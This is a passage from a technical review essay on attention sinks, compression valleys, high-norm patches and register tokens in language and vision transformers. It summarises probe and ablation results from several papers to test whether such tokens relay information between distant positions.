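Even if the drop is real, distance may not be the reason. At position 5, a head can attend to only a few tokens, and often none of them is useful, so it needs a sink for its attention. With more than 1,000 tokens available, there may be a useful one far more often. A real drop would also be hard to reconcile with the over-mixing account, since a model that predicts only from long contexts should need the most protection from over-mixing.

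### How mixing changes with depth

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examines six models layer by layer on 7,500 maths problems and divides the network into three phases. In the first phase, which covers roughly the first fifth of the layers (only the first layer in some models), attention is diffuse and tokens take in information from across the text. In the second, BOS develops massive activations, and most heads attend mainly to BOS until about 85% of the way through the network.

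In the last layers, the vectors of ordinary tokens grow until their lengths are closer to that of BOS. In models with rotary encodings, many heads then attend to the current token or the one before it, while models without these encodings return to broader mixing. The last layers of a typical current model are therefore strongly local by position because of these heads, not because of sinks.

Sinks in the middle layers coincide with a "compression valley", a sharp fall in the variety of the vectors. To measure it, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues put the vectors of all tokens in a table, one per row, and calculate its singular values $\sigma_j$, which give the strength of each independent direction. The entropy of their squared shares is

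$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}$$

and it is low when a few directions dominate. They prove that the strongest direction satisfies

$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R$$

where $M$ is the squared length of the BOS vector, $R$ is the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the others align with BOS.

One huge vector is enough to produce the valley. If the BOS vector is 1,000 times as long as each of 1,000 other token vectors, $M$ is a million and $R$ is a thousand, so a single direction holds at least 99.9% of the total and the entropy is at most 0.02 bits. The other vectors could still all point in different directions, so low entropy in this table is not evidence that ordinary tokens have become alike or mixed. Shi and colleagues also report that massive activations reduce the diversity of a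 model's vectors, and the same caution applies to any measure that includes the sink token.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues confirmed the cause in Llama 3 8B by removing what the first feed-forward block adds to BOS. The entropy then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02, and the sinks disappeared. In unmodified models, ordinary tokens evidently keep their content through the valley, because simple classifiers applied to the vectors work best between 25% and 75% of the way through the network.

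### Attending to oneself instead

Over-mixing is a reason for a head not to average over many tokens, but it doesn't explain why the head should attend to BOS, since each token could attend to itself instead. Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*. They call the alternative diagonal attention because the weights lie on the diagonal of the attention matrix. Diagonal attention stops all communication between tokens in that head but still lets the head update each token from its own content.

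Súkeník and colleagues counted heads with at least 40% of their attention on the diagonal, where each token attends to itself. These made up 6% of heads in GPT-2 medium, 9.5% in Gemma 7B and 0.6% in Llama 3.1 8B.

They also checked whether dense attention makes tokens alike once the residual stream, normalization and value matrices are taken into account. It doesn't have to, since they could construct value matrices that preserve every token's direction even when attention is uniform. In trained models, though, over-mixing is a real risk. About half of the heads met a condition under which, in their approximation, denser attention must increase similarity, and few met the condition for the opposite. Replacing the attention weights in Llama 3 8B with uniform ones also made the tokens considerably more alike.

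Sinks probably outnumber diagonal heads because they are cheaper to learn. A sink head needs only to distinguish BOS from everything else, while a diagonal head has to distinguish every token from every other. If $n$ tokens have mutually perpendicular vectors and $\kappa$ sets the sharpness of attention, the cost under weight decay is

$$\text{sink: } \kappa\sqrt{n} \qquad\qquad \text{diagonal: } \kappa n$$

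For 1,000 tokens, the cost of the diagonal pattern is about 32 times as high. Súkeník and colleagues trained single-block models on a copying task. Beyond 100 tokens, the total cost grew roughly as text length to the power of 0.09 with sinks and 0.94 with diagonal attention. Diagonal attention can still be better when tokens are easy to tell apart and its update is useful.

A model with diagonal heads in place of sinks would be just as local, so the absence of sinks does not imply a longer range. Diffusion language models, which write a text by refining all of it over several steps, also have sinks, and *One Token Is Enough* (2026) interprets these too as protection against over-mixing. But *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that these sinks often move from one step to the next and that masking them does little harm. Either the protection isn't essential in these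 models or another token can quickly take over the sink's role.

### Which dependence sinks remove

A sink can reduce attention to distant tokens more than attention to nearby ones, as in one first-layer head of Gemma 7B. Barbero and colleagues found that this head attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and to BOS otherwise. In their example, the value vector at BOS has the smallest norm and the one at the apostrophe has the largest, so the head makes a large update when the previous token is an apostrophe and almost none otherwise.

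Consider a simplified head of this kind that can attend to BOS, the previous token and 999 other tokens. BOS has a score of 10, and the 999 others have a score of 0. The previous token scores 15 if it is an apostrophe, which happens a tenth of the time, and 0 otherwise. The softmax then gives these average weights:

| | Previous token | 999 other tokens together | BOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the sink | 9.9% | 3.9% | 86.2% |
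| Without the sink | 10.1% | 89.9% | None |

On average, the sink reduces attention on the other tokens by a factor of 23 and barely changes the previous token's share. But in each individual case, it scales near and far weights equally. The averages differ because the sink takes most of the weight only when no other token has a high score. Without the sink, that weight would spread over the whole text, where most tokens are distant.

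If the high score belonged to a matching token 900 places back, the same calculation would give that token 9.9%. A sink removes indiscriminate attention but preserves attention to strong matches, however distant they are. Its effect on range therefore depends on which tokens the head scores highly. Sun, Canziani and colleagues observed that, apart from the sink, heads with sinks attend mostly to nearby tokens, so in these heads sinks make the model more local. In a retrieval head, a sink would suppress attention to irrelevant tokens and preserve attention to the distant match.

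Sinks probably reduce the dependence between tokens less than they reduce attention, since the values of hundreds of unrelated tokens partly cancel when a head averages them. But it is clear enough that in causal models, sinks at the first token weaken the links between ordinary pairs of distant tokens, mainly in the middle layers, whereas premise 5 requires hubs that strengthen those links.

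## High-norm patches and register tokens in vision transformers

Attention in a vision transformer is bidirectional, so a patch can both send information to the whole image and receive information from all of it. The first token of a text under a causal mask can't receive information from later tokens. Vision transformers are therefore a more promising place to look for the two-way hubs that the argument depends on.

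LOST, a method for finding objects in images without labels, located an object in 61.9% of the images in one test set when it used features from DINO, a vision transformer that Meta trained on unlabelled images. With features from DINOv2, a stronger successor, it located one in only 35.3%. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) traced this drop to a small number of patches with abnormally long vectors, and these patches are candidates for hub tokens.

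### Where high-norm patches appear

In the largest DINOv2 model, which has 40 layers, most patches end up with a vector of length between 0 and 100. The lengths form two clusters, which Darcet and colleagues divided with a cutoff of 150. About 2.4% of patches, or six in an image of 256, exceeded this cutoff, and their vectors were roughly ten times as long as usual.

These patches begin to stand out around layer 15, so other patches can draw information from them for more than half of the network. They appeared only after the first third of training, and only in the three largest of six DINOv2 model sizes.

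High-norm patches tend to occur in uniform background. Darcet and colleagues compared each patch's starting vector with those of its four neighbours and found that high-norm patches were unusually similar to their neighbours. A patch of sky surrounded by more sky adds little information to what its neighbours already contain, so the model loses little by using that position for something else. High-norm patches are also more common near the border of the image, probably because people tend to centre the subject of a photograph.

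A high norm doesn't by itself make a patch a hub, and the maps in this work that show high-norm patches receiving attention cover only attention from the class token. In *Artifacts and Attention Sinks*, Lu, Liao and colleagues (2025) examined attention from all positions in a large version of CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with captions. From layer 11 onwards, two or three high-norm patches out of 256 received a large share of attention from all the others. Apart from these sinks, most patches attended mainly to nearby patches. Premise 2 therefore holds for images, at least for links that carry information out of the hub.

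The links into the hub are less clear. In layers 9 and 10, just before they became sinks, these patches attended mostly to the class token and to themselves, so some of their information about the rest of the image may have come through the class token rather than directly from other patches.

### What a single patch reveals

To find out what high-norm patches contain, Darcet and colleagues used linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict some property from one vector. If it succeeds on new images, the vector must contain information about that property in an accessible form. These are the results for patches from the largest DINOv2 model, with the class token for comparison:

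| What the probe predicts | Normal patch | High-norm patch | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patch's position | 41.7% | 22.8% | |
| The patch's pixels (error) | 18.4 | 25.2 | |
| Model of aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Model of car | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |
| Species of bird | 18.6% | 84.9% | 91.3% |
| Type of scene (Places205) | 53.1% | 55.1% | 66.4% |
| ImageNet category | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |

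The model adds a positional vector to every patch at the start, so a high-norm patch must have lost positional information on the way through the network. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* and found an even larger difference. The probe identified the position correctly for 45.5% of normal patches and 7.6% of high-norm ones. Its predictions missed by an average of 0.67 places for normal patches and 7.4 for high-norm ones. Always guessing the centre would have missed by 14.15, which corresponds to a grid of 37 by 37 patches. When the probe was wrong, it missed by an average of only 1.2 places for normal patches, so it usually picked a neighbour, and by 8 places for high-norm ones.

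The pixel probe reconstructs the patch's own part of the image. Its error is larger for high-norm patches, which shows that they have also lost some of their original content.

For the remaining tests, Darcet and colleagues picked one patch at random from each image and used a probe to classify the whole image from it. A patch of sky contains nothing that identifies the aircraft next to it, so the probe can succeed only if the patch has taken in information from elsewhere. High-norm patches clearly have taken in such information, and it is specific to the image. This is part of what premise 4 requires, although other patches might not use that information.

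The advantage is much smaller on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 categories) and Places205. These are by far the largest datasets in the table, and more training examples may have helped the probe extract more from normal patches. But the gap on ImageNet also varies between experiments. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) reports 84.5% accuracy for high-norm patches in a smaller DINOv2 model and 73.3% for a central patch, which is more likely than a random patch to show the subject.

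Even at 65.8%, a random normal patch evidently combines local content with a lot of information about the rest of the image, so grid distance is an imperfect guide for normal patches too. It is a much worse guide for high-norm patches. If a high-norm patch in the top left corner holds information about an aircraft in the bottom right, the grid distance between them is almost no indication of how they are related.

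### Differences between models

Baxevanakis and colleagues also ran the probes on other models. They counted the top 2% of patches by norm as high-norm in each one:

| Model | Position, normal | Position, high-norm | ImageNet, normal | ImageNet, high-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | 45.5% | 7.6% | 50.0% | 68.3% |
| DINOv2-S | 28.1% | 19.2% | 55.6% | 57.0% |
| DeiT3-M | 7.5% | 7.1% | 69.2% | 79.0% |
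| OpenCLIP-B | 6.8% | 8.2% | 59.2% | 69.5% |
| Swin-S | 19.4% | 13.4% | 74.1% | 76.2% |
| PVT-b2 | 37.8% | 100% | 69.3% | 63.5% |

By this definition every model has high-norm patches, even DINOv2-S, a small model in which no patches stand out. Its high-norm and normal patches classify images about equally well, as expected. In DeiT3-M (trained on labelled images) and OpenCLIP-B (an open version of CLIP), high-norm patches contain more information about the whole image than normal ones do. But normal patches in these two models retain hardly any information about their position, so high-norm patches don't have noticeably less.

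Of the last two models, Swin restricts attention to windows, while PVT repeatedly merges patches into a coarser grid. In PVT, high-norm patches are worse than normal ones for classification, yet the probe always identifies their position. Baxevanakis and colleagues attribute this to convolutions that preserve the spatial layout. A simpler explanation may be that PVT's final grid has only 49 positions, so the top 2% is about one patch per image. If that patch were always in the same place, a probe could score 100% by always predicting that position.

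High-norm patches also occur in smaller models than the DINOv2 results suggest. OpenCLIP-B has at least as many as the much larger OpenCLIP-H, and Darcet and colleagues had already seen them in base-size OpenCLIP and DeiT-III models. The same group found none in a large masked autoencoder, a model that learns to fill in missing patches, and suspects that high-norm patches develop only in models trained to summarize the whole image.

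A patch can also attract a lot of attention without having a high norm. Baxevanakis and colleagues saw this in DINOv2-L and warn against treating the two properties as equivalent. They measured norms after the last layer, which may explain part of the mismatch. Jiang and colleagues found that the largest norms in this model shrink in the last layer, and they used the layer before it to identify high-norm patches.

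### Adding registers

Darcet and colleagues concluded that large models use uninformative patches to store and process information about the whole image. This is useful but destroys local information in those patches, so the researchers gave the model register tokens to use instead. A register token is an extra vector added to the sequence just after the patches are converted to vectors. Its starting value is learned and the same for every image. Registers and patches can attend to one another in every layer, and the model discards the registers at the end.

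In models trained with registers, no patches had abnormally long vectors. In DINOv2, only registers had them. Information about the whole image also moved to the registers. In a model with one register, a probe identified aircraft from the register 71.1% of the time, compared with 73.3% from a high-norm patch in the model without registers. Accuracy from normal patches was about 15% in both models.

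Darcet and colleagues trained three kinds of model with and without registers:

| Model | Registers | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation score | Depth error | Objects located by LOST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | No | 84.7% | 38.9 | 0.511 | 11.7% |
| DeiT-III | Yes | 84.7% | 39.1 | 0.512 | 27.1% |
| OpenCLIP | No | 78.2% | 26.6 | 0.702 | 38.8% |
| OpenCLIP | Yes | 78.1% | 26.7 | 0.661 | 37.1% |
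| DINOv2 | No | 84.3% | 46.6 | 0.378 | 35.3% |
| DINOv2 | Yes | 84.8% | 47.9 | 0.366 | 55.4% |

Segmentation means labelling each part of an image, and depth is the estimated distance from the camera. Both tasks depend on local information, which high-norm patches lose, and registers improved both a little in DINOv2. They improved object discovery much more. LOST, an object discovery method, starts from the patch that resembles the fewest others, on the assumption that it belongs to an object. A high-norm patch in the background may also resemble few others. Registers didn't improve object discovery in OpenCLIP, but LOST used that model's value vectors, in which the high-norm patches were hardly visible even without registers.

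One register was enough to remove the visible artifacts from DINOv2's attention maps and produced most of the improvement in segmentation and depth estimation. ImageNet accuracy continued to rise as Darcet and colleagues added registers, up to 16. In their other experiments they used four registers, which increased computation by less than 2%.

Registers make the patches more local, but not the network as a whole. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) points out that registers can move a sink without changing the pattern of routing through a single position. If a high-norm patch used to link distant parts of an image, a register can do the same.

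### How far away is a register?

A register has no row or column, so its grid distance from a patch is undefined. Measuring distance only between patches would ignore any information that travels through a register.

The obvious alternative is to give a register the same distance $c$ from every patch. If the result is to behave like an ordinary distance, the direct distance between two patches can't exceed the length of a detour through the register:

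$$d(i,j) \le d(i,r) + d(r,j) = 2c$$

On a grid of 16 by 16 patches, opposite corners are $15\sqrt{2} = 21.2$ units apart, so $c$ has to be at least 10.6. The register would then be about as far from a patch in the middle of the image as the corners are, even though the kind of sink that registers replace attracts a large share of that patch's attention. Setting $c = 1$ would reflect the attention better, but no two patches could then be more than two units apart, so the grid distances would be lost.

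This problem arises in practice when designing models with rotary encodings. *ViT-5* (2026) reports that if the encoding rotates the vectors of patches but not those of registers, a register's similarity to a patch depends partly on how far that patch's vectors rotate. Registers then favour some areas of the image for no useful reason. To address this, *ViT-5* gives registers their own two-dimensional rotary encoding, with a much higher frequency base than the one for patches. The registers formally have positions, but these are meant to reduce the effect of a patch's location.

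### Moving a hub

Jiang and colleagues showed that the hub's position hardly matters in models trained without registers either. In a base-sized OpenCLIP model, high-norm patches appear after the feed-forward block of layer 6. Fewer than ten of the block's neurons (the entries of its intermediate vector) are consistently very active at those patches. Jiang and colleagues called these register neurons and found similar ones in earlier layers and in DINOv2-L.

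To move a high-norm patch, they took each register neuron's highest activation anywhere in the image, copied it to a patch of their choice and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The chosen patch then developed a high norm and attracted the attention, while the norms of the original patches became normal. They could also arrange high-norm patches in the shape of a heart. The same changes to randomly chosen neurons had little effect.

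They then moved the activity outside the image, to an extra token that started as a vector of zeros. This gave an existing model a register without further training. In DINOv2-L, LOST located objects in 53.8% of images, up from 32.2% and close to the 56.2% for a model trained with registers. Accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 86.3%.

The new token contained information about the whole image. A probe classified ImageNet pictures from it with 84.5% accuracy, the same as from a high-norm patch. The token began with no content and had no part in training, so the rest of the network must be able to fill a hub wherever it is. In DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, a hub's contents therefore seem to depend little on its grid position.

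Moving a hub onto a patch also suppresses that patch's content. CLIP can misclassify an object if someone has written the name of something else on it. On about 1,000 such images, the text caused a misclassification 50.5% of the time. When Jiang and colleagues moved the high norms onto the patches that contained the text, this rate dropped to 7.5%, almost the same as when they covered the text in the image (7.6%). They take this as a sign that a high-norm patch's local information is lost and not transferred elsewhere.

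OpenCLIP needs a hub of some kind. Setting its register neurons to zero without moving their activity elsewhere reduced its accuracy on ImageNet by about 20%.

### Replacements for masked patches

If a model's high-norm patches are masked in the middle layers, other patches replace them. Lu and colleagues masked the strongest sink in CLIP from layer 9 onwards and reran the next few layers. Another patch then developed a high norm and became a sink. When they masked that one too, a third replaced it, and so on. The replacements appeared in a roughly fixed order for each image.

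Lu and colleagues attribute this to competition between potential sinks. In layers 9 and 10, the values from each potential sink reduce the activations of the others, so a patch with a small initial advantage grows while the others stay small. Removing the dominant sink lets the next one grow. Masking is therefore a poor test of whether patches depend on a hub, since the model may have formed a new one.

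Replacement sinks don't have time to form in the last layers. Lu and colleagues identified the sinks and their potential replacements, and swapped them for nearby normal patches in those layers. CLIP then ranked a correct caption first for 57.7% of images in one collection, up from 56.1%, and the correct image first for 37.5% of captions, up from 35.3%. The class token evidently gains more from normal patches than from sinks there, though the sinks may still have been useful to it in earlier layers.

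### Replacing the contents of registers

The probes show that registers contain information about the image. To test whether the model uses this information, Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, replaced the registers' vectors after every layer in small versions of DINOv2 with registers and of its successor DINOv3. The replacements were the layer's average vector over 5,000 images, random noise with the same mean and variance, and the registers of a different image.

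| Contents of the registers | DINOv2 classification | DINOv2 segmentation | DINOv3 classification | DINOv3 segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.3% | 71.3% | 62.0% | 78.5% |
| Zeros | 48.4% | 61.7% | 25.4% | 47.6% |
| Average | 67.0% | 71.6% | 62.1% | 78.6% |
| Noise | 67.0% | 71.5% | 62.0% | 78.6% |
| Another image's registers | 67.8% | 71.2% | 62.0% | 78.6% |

Only replacing the registers with zeros did serious damage. If the models depended on information about the specific image in their registers, they should have done worse with registers from another image, but they performed as well as before. The results were the same for matching corresponding points in two images, and for larger, base-sized versions of both models. These models need their registers to contain something typical, but it can be the same for every image. This is a serious problem for premise 4, because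 a hub that works equally well with constant content isn't passing on anything about one patch that another patch needs.

The replacements did change the patches slightly. In DINOv2, the average cosine similarity between a patch's new and original vectors was about 0.95 to 0.96, so some image-specific information may normally reach the patches, but it made no difference to these tasks. Parodi and colleagues note that the result might not hold after fine-tuning for a particular task.

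Both sizes they tested are also below the size at which high-norm patches appeared in DINOv2, so there may have been less for the registers to take over. For DINOv2-L, Jiang and colleagues combined the four trained registers into a single artificial one by keeping the largest entry in each channel. Its contribution to the other tokens had a cosine similarity of 0.83 with that of all four. They suggest that the registers' main role may be to hold large activations, but the remaining difference could reflect other functions.

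The class token is another possible hub. Parodi and colleagues found that replacing it with its average reduced classification to chance, and they contrast this with the registers. But the classifier reads the class token, which would have been identical for every image, so classification had to fall to chance. The result doesn't show whether patches get information from one another through the class token. Setting the class token to zero cut the segmentation score from 70.8% to 33.7% in DINOv2 without registers, but by less than one point with them. The large drop has the same weakness as the results from setting registers to zero.

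*Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens in Vision Transformers* (Varma, Rufail and colleagues, October 2026) reports a larger effect from replacing registers with their averages, also in a small DINOv2 model. Replacing one register lowered the similarity of the model's representations by only about 0.01, but replacing a second lowered it by about 0.50. This is hard to reconcile with the small changes that Parodi and colleagues saw after replacing all four. The difference may come from how each group carried out the replacement.

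Varma and colleagues also split the registers' vectors into separate features. Removing the five most active features reduced similarity by 48%, and removing the five least active reduced it by 47%. If the model had depended on particular information, the choice of features should have mattered. The result looks more like the general disruption that zeros cause. Parodi and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they tested several kinds of replacement on actual tasks and in two sizes of model.

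In other models, different registers may have different functions. *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that, in image generators that work directly on pixels, the registers with the highest norms were the least useful for classifying images, while those with moderate norms contained varied information about the whole image. DINOv2's patches show the opposite pattern, so a high norm does not reliably indicate that a token contains a summary of the image.

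Some recent designs use registers to relay information. *VGGT-Ω* (2026) describes a model for sets of images that adds registers to each image, uses them to exchange information between images and keeps them for later tasks. *RATS! Patches Talk Through Registers* (2026) describes a design in which registers collect information from the patches, exchange it among themselves and then send it back to the patches. Replacing the contents of these registers with an average would remove the information they are meant to pass on.

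## Empty and broadcasting sinks in bidirectional models

A patch or register in a vision transformer can have the two-way links that premise 3 requires. The information it sends depends on its value vector, which an attention map doesn't show.

In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues distinguish two kinds of sink that produce the same bright vertical stripe on an attention map. A null sink has a value vector close to zero, so a head that should do nothing can attend to it. They call this an "adaptive NOP", after the processor instruction that does nothing. A broadcasting sink has a value vector of ordinary size and adds a shared vector to every position that attends to it.

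### Size and rank

Suppose a head gives a sink $s$ at least $1-\varepsilon$ of its attention and should add nothing. The other tokens together have a weight of at most $\varepsilon$, so their combined contribution can't be longer than $\varepsilon V$, where $V$ is the length of the longest value vector. Nothing else is available to cancel the sink's contribution. If the head's output is no longer than $\delta$, it follows that

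$$\|v_s\| \le \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V}{1-\varepsilon}$$

A perfect sink that adds nothing ($\varepsilon = \delta = 0$) must therefore have a value vector of zero. If the sink gets 90% of the attention, its value vector can be at most a ninth as long as the longest one. At 50% the limit is $V$, which is no restriction, because the other tokens' value vectors could cancel the sink's at any permitted length.

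Now let the sink have an ordinary value. Stack the head's outputs in a table $O$, one row per position, and let $a$ be the column of weights that the positions give to the sink. Then

$$O \approx a\, v_s^{\top}$$

with an error of at most $\varepsilon V$ in any row. Each row is approximately a multiple of the same vector, so the table has a rank of about one. This restricts what a hub can pass on. Within one head, a sink can't send details of the sky to one patch and details of a wing to another.

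Broadcasting also differs from over-mixing. If every patch gives the sink a weight of exactly 1, they all move by the same vector, so the differences between them don't change.

Neither result depends on whether $v_s$ changes from one image to the next. A vector that is identical for every image also produces a rank-one update, so although size and rank can separate null sinks from broadcasting ones, they can't show whether premise 4 holds.

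### Two toy tasks

Fesser and colleagues trained tiny transformers on tasks that call for one kind of sink or the other. Each input was a sequence of 32 random vectors with 64 entries. In the null task, a single head had to output zero for every token on one side of a fixed plane and reproduce the token itself on the other side. To output zero, the head learned to attend to one token whose value shrank towards zero, though it could also have averaged many values that cancel out.

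In the broadcasting task, a two-layer model had to find the token with the largest component along a fixed direction and add a rotated copy of it to every position. The model learned to attend to that token from every position, and the token's value vector kept about the same norm as the others.

They then changed the sinks in trained models. For this they used a variant of the null task with a dedicated token that the head could use as a sink. Tokens that needed no update gave it 99.3% of their attention and the others gave it 1.2%. Its value was about 125 times shorter than an ordinary one. The table gives the mean squared error on each task:

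| Change to the sink | Null task | Broadcasting task, second layer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019 | 0.048 |
| Value set to zero | 0.019 | 3.07 |
| Sink value from another input | 0.019 | 1.95 |
| Ordinary value from another input | 0.500 | 2.01 |
| No attention to the sink | 0.144 | 2.27 |

Replacing the null sink's value with zero or with a sink value from another input had no effect, but the head still needed the sink as a destination for its attention. In the broadcasting task, a sink value from another input did as much damage as an ordinary value. However, the error measured against the other input's correct answer fell from 1.91 to 0.23 with that input's sink value, so the model was now broadcasting the other input's message. An ordinary value raised that error to 2.12.

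The first layer of the same model is a warning about zeros. It gave the source token 93% of its attention, and setting that token's value to zero raised the error to 4.37, more than any change in the table. Swapping in the source value from another input raised it only to 0.10. The layer needed something there, but hardly any of the message travelled through it. (In the paper's main example of this task, the first layer does the sending, so the task evidently doesn't determine the layer.)

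Even the successful broadcast doesn't demonstrate what the argument about locality requires, which is a hub that both collects information from other tokens and sends it out. The source token sends its own content and doesn't have to collect anything from the other 31 tokens, so a hub with only outgoing links could solve the task.

### Both kinds in DINOv2

In large DINOv2 and OpenCLIP models, the class token is the main sink in the early layers, and patches are the main sinks in the deeper ones. The sinks are specific to certain heads. In DINOv2-L, some heads have a sink for nearly 80% of images, while the heads next to them never have one.

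Fesser and colleagues measured the length of the value and the rank of the update for every sink they detected in DINOv2-G, the largest model, and found two clusters. Sinks in early and middle layers had values less than 0.2 times the normal length, as expected of null sinks. Sinks in deeper layers had values of normal length and updates with a rank of about one. Only the deeper group might link distant patches, and its depth fits that of the high-norm patches, which begin to stand out around layer 15 of 40.

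Both kinds of sink persist in DINOv2-G with registers. The registers attract nearly all the attention that used to go to sinks among the patches and the class token. Most of the resulting sinks are null, and a smaller group broadcasts.

### Values from another image

Fesser and colleagues intervened on these pretrained models and measured how far the patches' final vectors moved. At null sinks, setting the value to zero or replacing it with a sink value from another image moved the vectors little. Substituting an ordinary value or removing attention to the sink moved them much more, as in the toy task.

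Setting a broadcasting sink's value to zero, or removing the attention to it, changed the patches substantially. Replacing the value with a sink value from another image, or with the head's average sink value, changed them much less than replacing it with an ordinary value. In the toy model, the two kinds of replacement were about equally bad. Fesser and colleagues conclude that these heads broadcast largely the same thing for every image.

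To see what this leaves open, split the sink's value into its average over images and a part that is specific to the image:

$$v_s = \bar{v} + u$$

Let $\bar{v}$ have length 10 and $u$ have length 1, with all the directions unrelated. Setting the value to zero then changes it by about 10, replacing it with the average changes it by 1, and replacing it with another image's value changes it by about 1.4. Replacing it with an unrelated ordinary value of length 10 changes it by about 14. Premise 4 concerns only $u$, but most of the damage from zeroing comes from losing $\bar{v}$. Comparison with an ordinary value is also a lenient test, because that replacement causes the largest change of the four. "Much smaller" is compatible with a $u$ that is small but not zero.

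A small $u$ would also explain why these results don't contradict those of Darcet and colleagues, whose probes could identify an aircraft from a single high-norm patch. A probe learns from thousands of examples to ignore whatever is constant and amplify what varies, so it can succeed even if the informative part is a tenth of the vector. It also has access to the whole vector, whereas a head in a ViT-Large-type model reduces the 1,024 entries to a value with 64, and the information about the aircraft may be mostly in directions that the head's value matrix discards. Even if the tested heads don't pass this information on, other heads that give the hub only moderate attention might.

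The register swaps by Parodi and colleagues cover that possibility, because they replaced the registers' whole vectors after every layer, so no head could get at the original content. They too could decode an image's class from individual registers. The size of the remaining effect on the patches differs between models. For vectors of equal length, a cosine similarity of $c$ corresponds to a shift of $\sqrt{2-2c}$ times that length:

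| Registers replaced with | Shift of the patches, small DINOv2 | Shift of the patches, small DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Their average | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| Another image's registers | 0.31 | 0.06 |

In DINOv3, almost nothing specific to the image seems to reach the patches through the registers, even though the class token gives the registers 29% of its attention in the last layer. In DINOv2, a shift of 0.3 made no difference to the tested tasks but is too large to dismiss. Premise 4 therefore holds weakly in DINOv2 and barely at all in DINOv3.

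### What would count as relaying

For a hub $k$ to relay information from patch $j$ to patch $i$, a change at $j$ has to change what $k$ sends, and that has to change $i$. For a small change and a single head, with the attention weights held fixed, the relayed effect is

$$\Delta x_i \approx A_{ik}\, W_O W_V\, \frac{\partial \tilde{x}_k}{\partial x_j}\, \Delta x_j$$

Most of the evidence concerns one factor at a time. High attention means that $A_{ik}$ is large, and a successful probe shows that $\tilde{x}_k$ depends on other patches. The product of these two factors can still be tiny if $W_V$ removes the part of $\tilde{x}_k$ that varies.

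A direct test would be to cover the tail of an aircraft in a photograph, run the model, record only the hub's vectors, and insert them into a run on the original photograph. Any change in a patch at the opposite corner must have come through the hub. Dividing that change by the total change in the patch when the tail is covered would roughly estimate how much of the patch's dependence on the tail passes through the hub.

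Fesser et al. and Parodi et al. swapped values between whole images, which is a coarser but usually harsher test. A different photograph changes everything a hub could have collected, so if the swap barely changes the other patches, covering one tail should normally change them even less. Relaying looks weak for the heads and registers in these tests. The main remaining gap is that the register swaps used only small and base-sized models.

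### Gates and a pathway without a position

Gates on the output of attention heads nearly eliminated sinks in language models and should make null sinks unnecessary in image models too. Fesser and colleagues added such gates to a ViT-Large model that they trained from scratch with LeJEPA, a method for learning from unlabelled images.

For broadcasting they built a replacement, a global pathway. In each layer it forms a weighted average over all the tokens and returns the result to every token:

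$$g = \sum_j \pi_j\, W_V^{G} \tilde{x}_j, \qquad x_i \leftarrow x_i + o_i + \gamma_i\, W_O^{G}\, g$$

The weights $\pi_j$ sum to one, and $\gamma_i$, between 0 and 1, controls how much token $i$ receives. The vector $g$ has no position in the sequence, so no token can attend to it. On the toy broadcasting task, a model with this pathway still broadcast through attention, with 91% of it on one token in the second layer. The broadcast moved to the pathway only after Fesser and colleagues penalized the part of the attention output shared by all tokens. The largest share of attention on any token then fell to 6%, while the error stayed about the same.

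In the image models, a token counted as a sink if at least 90% of the tokens gave it at least half their attention. A sink was classed as null if the length of its value vector was at most 0.2 times the average, and as broadcasting if it was at least 0.5 times the average.

| Model | Null sinks per image | Broadcasting sinks per image | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
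| Standard | 0.25 | 0.09 | 60.2% | 60.1 |
| Gates | 0.00 | 3.80 | 61.0% | 59.5 |
| Global pathway with penalty | 0.00 | 0.04 | 54.9% | 52.7 |
| Gates and global pathway with penalty | 0.03 | 0.53 | 60.6% | 61.0 |

Gates removed the null sinks but raised the number of broadcasting sinks from 0.09 to 3.80 per image. The global pathway cut that number to 0.53. Fesser and colleagues interpret this as a reorganization in which sinks serve shared communication once heads can do nothing by closing their gates. In their view, the pathway can then take over much of that communication.

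However, the value-based labels are less reliable in the gated models. A gate acts after the head has collected its values, so a head with a closed gate adds almost nothing, even if it attends to large values. Some of the 3.80 sinks may belong to idle heads whose sink values no longer have to be small. The penalty would also discourage these sinks, because it applies to the attention output before the gate.

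Each model was trained only once, and the two models with the pathway also started with a much larger scale on their attention and feed-forward outputs, which may account for part of the drop to 0.53. The disappearance of null sinks also depends on the counting rule. When every token had to give the sink half its attention, the standard model already had only 0.02 null sinks per image. Broadcasting sinks still increased under that stricter rule, from 0.02 to 1.56.

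Fesser and colleagues examined 368 heads in each model, so even 3.80 sinks per image involve about 1% of the heads, whereas a majority of heads in large language models have sinks. The counting rules differ, however.

The pathway also matters to positional locality because it takes in information from every token and can return it to every token within a single layer. Distant patches in such a model could therefore exchange information through $g$ even if the attention map looked entirely local.

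### Moving sinks in diffusion language models

Text models can also be bidirectional. A masked diffusion language model starts with its whole answer masked. At each step it predicts all the masked tokens and fills in those with the highest-confidence predictions. In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models*, Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues examined three such models, LLaDA-8B, Dream-7B and MMaDA-8B.

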